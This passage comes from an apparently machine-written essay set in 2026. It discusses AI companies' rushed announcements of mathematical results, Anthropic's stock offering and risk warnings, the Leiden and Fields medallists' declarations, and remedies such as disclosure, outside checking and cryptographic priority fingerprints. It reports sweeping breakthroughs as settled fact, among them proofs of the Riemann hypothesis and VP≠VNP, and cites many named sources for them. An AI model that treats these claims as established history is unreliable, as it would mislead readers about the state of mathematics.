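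The timing gave him some support. Days earlier, Amodei had told an interviewer that AI's rapid growth was a sign "that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Stan pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) that in June both companies had published warnings, released new models and submitted draft filings within a fortnight.

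One reply is that the law requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. A company can be sued for leaving out a warning, and a clear warning can help it defend itself, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted these pages whatever its executives believed. This answers the charge for the prospectus, but not for Amodei's interviews, which the law didn't require.

A better defense of Amodei's interviews is that his warnings are much older than the offering. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems might cause accidents. Ten months before the draft filing, Fortune (2025) described him as outspoken about AI's risks. This is strong evidence that he is sincere, though a sincere warning can still help a business. When he published a long essay on AI's dangers in January, Fortune (2026) observed that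 his remedies also suited Anthropic's brand, but was careful not to call him insincere.

The sales documents count against Burry. If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it should have emphasized the danger in them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI risk closely, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound normal. His standard is demanding because he believes the danger is grave, but the most widely quoted promise in the roadshow, which was about curing disease, is consistent with his reading.

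The warnings also have drawbacks for Anthropic. Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's remarks "panic-inducing" in October (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. An investor who took that literally should pay 10 to 25 per cent less for the shares, unless the warning also raised their estimate of what the technology could earn. Now that the shares trade, economists could measure how the price moves after each warning. Until they do, Burry has identified a possible benefit to the company but has not shown that it is the motive for the warnings.

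### Where investor law and scientific custom differ

Securities law is stricter about conflicts of interest than scientific publishing is. A prospectus must identify who is selling shares, and Bercea reports that the sellers were Anthropic's seven co-founders, Amodei among them, who together sold about 23.6 million shares for nearly $2 billion. Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that preventing AI's harms was "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". Few scientific papers declare a conflict so plainly, and the company was not obliged to declare one in its blog posts about biology. An honest mistake in a prospectus can also cost the company money, while a scientist who makes one normally just publishes a correction.

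But the law protects only people who bought shares, and not all of them. Under the main provision on prospectuses, buyers can recover only the part of a loss that falls below the offering price. Someone who bought Anthropic at $111.50 and sold at $90 would get nothing, because $90 is above the $83 offering price. Open-market buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which is hard once employees start selling theirs. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who says he noticed the ART repeats first, has no claim under these laws for lost credit, regardless of any statements about discovery in the prospectus.

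The time limit on lawsuits is another weakness. Investors must sue over a prospectus within three years of the offering, so their right to sue will expire by November 2029, but Amodei's forecast runs until 2036. Scientists can refute a colleague's claim decades later. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to safety. The listing will also make predictions about medicine less risky for the company, because listed companies generally have the legal protection for forecasts that Anthropic lacked during the roadshow.

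## The mathematicians' declarations and the arguments over announcing first

Securities law gives investors some protection from misleading announcements, but a mathematician who loses credit for an idea has no regulator to complain to. In 2026 thousands of mathematicians signed at least one of two public declarations about how AI companies treat their subject. Neither has legal force, but they started a serious argument about whether companies should announce results as early as they do.

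### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June, 13 days after OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Work on the declaration had begun in September 2025, when about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University. Sixteen people then spent eight months on the 11-page text. One of them, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, recalled "a long, arduous process" in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

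The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's main worldwide body, endorsed the declaration. Gizmodo reported that more than 130 people had signed when it came out, and *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) reported more than 2,100 signatures by 11 June. The mathematician Peter Scholze called it "a wonderful declaration" in an article from Leiden University (2026).

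In a passage on how mathematicians evaluate results, the authors object that companies often announce results through press releases and blog posts without a research paper, seeking publicity "on market timelines" before other mathematicians have judged the work. Reports then overstate what the automated tools did and understate the human work behind them. The authors also object to using particular mathematical tasks to measure how well a commercial product reasons in general.

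The complaint about missing papers fits some cases better than others. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who led the project, gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof, whose methods Google DeepMind published more than a year after announcing the system. OpenAI's unit distance result is a poor example, because the company released the full proof and a paper by nine experts on the same day. "Market timelines" is also vague, since it could refer to fundraising, product launches or a race with a rival. The evidence that rivalry has hurried announcements is much stronger than the evidence that fundraising has.

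The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose in each paper what software and computing they used, and to take full responsibility for the proofs and citations. Because AI models often leave out their sources, it asks people who use them to search harder for earlier work and to state in the paper if they cannot trace an idea. It also asks mathematicians not to credit an AI system as an author.

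The authors write that mathematical societies and funders should insist on peer-reviewed publication and support laboratories that are independent of industry. Societies and funders might also require a human description of the main ideas in a machine-made proof. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the authors advise governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

The requests to companies are much shorter. The authors concede that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. They ask that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and that they let employees speak openly about company policy. Taken literally, the first request is demanding, since those standards include human authors, complete citations and peer review. But the authors do not say who would judge whether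 a company has complied, or how long it should wait before announcing.

### The medallists' declaration and its critics

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the other declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they had considered the matter too urgent for wide consultation.

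The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other people then simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions in quantity, and if they treat solutions as the goal, a solution no longer shows that anyone understands more than before. The medallists add that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", without leaving time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism.

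The declaration contains no specific rules. The medallists want mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they do not tell an OpenAI researcher who wants to comply how long to wait, whom to consult or what to publish.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, was left "completely dissatisfied". He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that corporations obviously have commercial aims, and that the profession looks naive when it complains about them after Terence Tao spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now has conflicted feelings about it.

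Doğan also pointed out that academia rewards output. Hiring committees judge postdocs by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He argued that it would be strange to build institutions that reward producing results and then blame machines for producing them efficiently. This is a good criticism of the profession, and the medallists could have proposed changes to hiring or prizes, but it doesn't excuse the companies. If counting theorems was a poor measure when a mathematician proved two or three a year, it is a worse one when a company can release hundreds.

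In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Pachter (2026) pointed out that the medallists had written their letter condemning haste in a hurry themselves. But a hasty statement of opinion does less harm than a hasty claim of discovery, because it doesn't deprive anyone of credit for a theorem. Pachter also disputed the medallists' statement that the profession nurtures its students and ideas "with great care". Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, was told when she was looking for a job that "people did not hire women". Academics have plainly denied people recognition even when AI companies were not involved.

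Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agreed that mathematics was in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by 6 each time. He did not prove anything about Fermat's theorem, but he found that repeated differences eventually become constant for every power, and he understood the subject much better when he later studied it.

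Gowers's main objection was to the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers thinks the subject has benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He also feared that the profession would split into hostile camps.

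Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works for Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists more completely. In his response, published alongside Doğan's, he argued that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not digested. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He therefore saw a machine-checked proof as another tool for mathematicians, even if nobody yet understands it. He said that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude, which satellite navigation made unnecessary.

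Nguyen is right that an unexplained theorem is worth having. His comparison with navigation is weaker, because a sailor wants only the ship's position, whereas a mathematician usually wants to know why a theorem holds. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that this understanding matters in practice, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to ask next, so answers alone are less useful than they look. András Juhász of the University of Oxford takes a position between the two in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

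### The case for announcing at once

Students choosing careers and governments writing policy need to know what AI can do. Only the company knows what its unreleased model did last week, so if it waits a year for a journal, everybody else plans with old information. Researchers also lose time when a company stays silent. If 40 people each spend half their time on a problem that a company has secretly solved, every month of silence uses up 20 person-months of work. They may learn something from that work, as Gowers did, but many would rather have known that the problem was already solved.

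These are good reasons to announce within weeks rather than years and to publish failures as well as successes, but they seldom require announcing within hours.

Lean supports a quicker schedule. Refereeing is slow partly because checking a long proof is slow, and a computer can now do that part. Yates (2026) pointed out in November, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, that an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. That need not take months, so Lean removes most of the case for waiting on grounds of correctness, though not on grounds of credit or clarity. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that just under half of the results OpenAI released this year came with Lean proofs, so this argument doesn't apply to the rest.

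Academics also publicise work before anyone has reviewed it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a lecture in June 1993, and newspapers around the world reported it. Checking then revealed a serious gap, which he repaired with Richard Taylor more than a year later. Most mathematicians today post a preprint before they send a paper to a journal. A company can fairly claim to be doing the same if it publishes a complete paper on the day of its announcement, but not if it publishes only a blog post, which gives specialists little to check. A preprint also normally has a named author whose reputation will suffer if the references are bad.

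Finally, a company might answer that it never agreed to academic customs. Doğan accepts this as a description, writing that these corporations "are not governed by our norms". Sending a paper to a journal before talking to reporters is a professional convention that outsiders have no general duty to follow, but everyone has a duty to describe other people's contributions truthfully. Similarly, a novelist who belongs to no writers' society still may not copy another novelist's chapter. In any case, OpenAI gave up part of this defence in August, when it told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

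### The case for waiting

Most readers cannot tell whether a theorem is deep, so they depend on experts. When specialists see a result only when reporters do, the company's description shapes the first stories before anyone can correct it. Harris, one of the Leiden authors, worries that news media repeat industry publicity uncritically. Mathematicians did criticise the August and September announcements within days, and journalists reported what they said, as the companies can point out, but the criticism came too late for anyone who read only the first headline. Giving a few independent specialists the paper a week early would largely meet the objection.

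The critics' best evidence concerns credit, because both the August and September announcements left out people whose ideas the proofs depended on. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, wrote that the Navier–Stokes solution felt like a loss rather than a triumph, partly because much of the news coverage did not mention Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A company has little incentive to spend longer looking for sources when omissions harm other people. It could argue that its model has absorbed too many papers for anyone to trace an idea to its source, and that human authors overlook things too, but the difficulty of tracing sources is a reason to search for longer.

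Some mathematicians also fear that secrecy will spread. A mathematician with a partial proof normally gives talks about it and gets help from the audience. Those talks become risky if a company can hear a rumour of the proof and set thousands of agents to finishing it. Portegies told Scientific American that with AI proofs, people often "retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest. The evidence so far is remarks like this and a few individual cases, such as that of the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who stopped using Claude.

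Secrecy is also older than AI companies. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. Publishing a full proof early is a form of openness, so it seems odd to blame early announcement for secrecy. The objection applies better to companies that start work on a problem because of a rumour about a rival, and to those that leave users unsure what happens to their drafts. Still, the publicity for announcing first gives companies a reason to chase rumours.

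The medallists' worry about understanding is only partly an argument for waiting. With a few more weeks, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge would have published a readable account of their Euler proof. But no company would accept a delay long enough to turn a proof of thousands of pages into a textbook chapter. Tao's deeper concern, in a passage Baker quotes, is about solving problems too soon. Mathematicians pose many problems for the ideas that people develop while attempting them, so a sudden machine solution could be "a net negative for the progress of mathematics as a whole".

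Whether he is right depends on how many people stop working once they know the answer. The Navier–Stokes case is mildly encouraging. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after OpenAI's proof, and in November they announced that a fluid can blow up with no outside force at all, which was the question most specialists cared about. But they already had a strong reason to continue, which a doctoral student with no result yet might lack. To give people a new reason, Sanderson (2026) suggests in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians who find a compelling "motivated explanation" of a result should get the kind of academic credit that used to go to whoever proved it.

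### What would help

A statement of interests is the easiest remedy, and it would be most useful from the outside experts whom companies quote and from employees who own shares. Gowers's post is a good example. He wrote that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, that he has had early access to some models and free access to others, and that the company has never paid him. This takes one sentence and lets readers decide how far to discount his views.

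Reporting failures and the cost of computing takes more effort but is still easy for a company that keeps logs. The Leiden Declaration already asks individual mathematicians for a section on tools and computational resources, so companies could use the same format. A university can judge from the cost whether it could have done the work itself. Baker objected that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes using a model nobody outside the company could use, and he fears that access to computing will decide who can do research. An approximate cost and the number of problems attempted would reveal little about the size of a company's model, which it may want to keep from rivals.

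Outside checking worked well in May, when OpenAI consulted nine mathematicians about one short proof, but by October its collection held 719 manuscripts. If checking the credit and main claims of each took 20 hours at $100 an hour, the total would be 14,380 hours and about $1.4 million. That is less than a tenth of the $15 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation set aside in October for mathematicians who evaluate AI research. There is therefore enough money, but too few specialists with time to spare. For the checks to count as independent, the company should not choose the reviewers, and they should be free to publish what they find.

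A compulsory waiting period is harder to arrange, because each company would wait only if it trusted its rivals to wait. The organisers of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad asked AI companies to delay their announcements, but the request didn't reach all of them, and one company announced before the others. A dated cryptographic fingerprint of the proof would help, because a company could later show that it had the result first.

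The earlier model of when to announce can illustrate how much this might change. In that example, a 20 per cent chance of losing a prize worth 100 meant an expected loss of 20 from waiting, while checking saved only 10, so the company announced at once. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 comes from scientific priority and 40 from headlines. If mathematicians accept the fingerprint as proof of priority, a company that waits risks only the headlines, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8. That is less than the 10 saved by checking, so the company waits. The fingerprint would need an expiry date, or companies could claim results and then withhold them for years.

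When two groups know about each other's work, they can release it together. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay containing the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had worked on for two decades without publishing. Darwin's friends had writings by both men read at the same meeting in London. This is a famous example of settling a priority dispute decently, though nobody asked Wallace, who was in what is now Indonesia, for his consent. Today two groups could agree on a joint release in advance, ideally through a mathematician whom neither employs.

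Writing to the mathematicians whose papers OpenAI mainly relied on would have done more good in August than any of these steps. Two weeks would usually be long enough for them to reply.

### Who signs a machine's proof

The Leiden authors want humans to take credit and responsibility for every result. OpenAI argues that putting people's names on a proof that a machine found would be dishonest, and it signs its papers as a company. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic lists Claude as an author, though the company's September biology paper named only people.

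A name on a paper gives credit and identifies someone who must answer for mistakes, and each side is defending one of these functions. OpenAI has a point about credit, but a model can't answer for mistakes, and a company of several thousand people does it badly. Some medical journals separate the two functions by asking for a guarantor, a person who accepts responsibility for the whole paper. An AI company could write that its model found the proof, list what each staff member did, and name one employee who checked the references and will deal with complaints.

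Journals are unlikely to assess how much an AI contributed to a paper. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that editors should judge only the mathematics. He supports this but asks who will then distinguish a mathematician's work from an AI's, since hiring and prize committees have relied on journals to identify good mathematicians.

Academic mathematicians have become much more open about their own use of AI. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had risen from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half by late November. The increase must reflect both greater use and greater candour, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

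Colleagues are applying pressure too. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking a week of new papers in two fields for statements on AI, partly so that he could remind authors of their duty to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to make detailed statements compulsory. He opens with his own, which lists what he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look up and states that he wrote all the text himself. Journals and conferences could enforce such a rule by rejecting mathematicians' papers, but they could not enforce it on a company that publishes on its own website.

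### The releases of October to December 2026

The major results of late 2026 met the demand for correctness better than the demand for explanation.

| Result | Who announced it, and when | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October; Anthropic also in October | Lean proof from OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, 20 November | Four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean |
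| VP and VNP are different | Anthropic, then OpenAI a few hours later, late November | Papers and Lean proofs from both |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | OpenAI, 24 November | Paper, with the exponent proved in Lean |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | OpenAI, 4 December | Six papers, with the main result proved in Lean |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making n variables true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, but for any such c, the new algorithm takes fewer steps once n is large enough. Many results in computer science assumed the hypothesis, so researchers needed to know quickly that it had failed. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist,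 reported that people had posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that researchers can soon make sense of a machine's proof.

Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. A public fingerprint from that date would have let anyone confirm this.

OpenAI released its work on matrix multiplication in two parts. In October it published a faster method, which multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 operations, and in November it published a proof that no method can do substantially better. According to Andreas Maier, outside researchers have since independently proved that the faster method works. Specialists had several weeks to study the method before the November proof appeared, whether or not OpenAI planned this.

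The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is at the other extreme. Alpöge estimated that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages, and Pagel writes that no human has read the Lean code. A referee could do little with such a proof, so insisting on ordinary peer review here would mean never announcing it. A guide to the main ideas, which the Leiden declaration suggests institutions might require, would be more useful. The announcement was otherwise modest. Alpöge put it on his personal website under his own name and wrote that he believed he had a proof. Anthropic had priced its shares two days earlier, so the announcement came too late to raise the offering price, though it could still affect trading.

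The race over VP and VNP was closer. These are algebraic relatives of P and NP, the classes in computer science's best-known open question, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that they differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI shared its proof a few hours after Anthropic. Writing and checking such a paper takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have already done most of the work, and it probably published when it did because Anthropic had. The two companies could have released their proofs together without either losing much.

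OpenAI's result of 4 December, which the website GeekRadar reported, shows that some four-dimensional spaces can be matched to the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The result is too recent for anyone to have assessed its treatment of earlier work.

Delaying an announcement can also cause problems. Over the Thanksgiving weekend a rumour spread that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly, which would have broken much of the encryption that protects the internet. On Monday 30 November the company announced a far more limited result, an algorithm that attacked an encryption method few people use and needed a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that Anthropic had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok". The company could have stopped the rumour with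 a single sentence on the Friday, without hurrying out a paper.

Since the first declaration, OpenAI has accepted responsibility for the correctness of its results and pledged money for reviewing. Neither commitment includes a waiting period, a named person responsible for the references, or a promise to consult the people whose work a proof uses.
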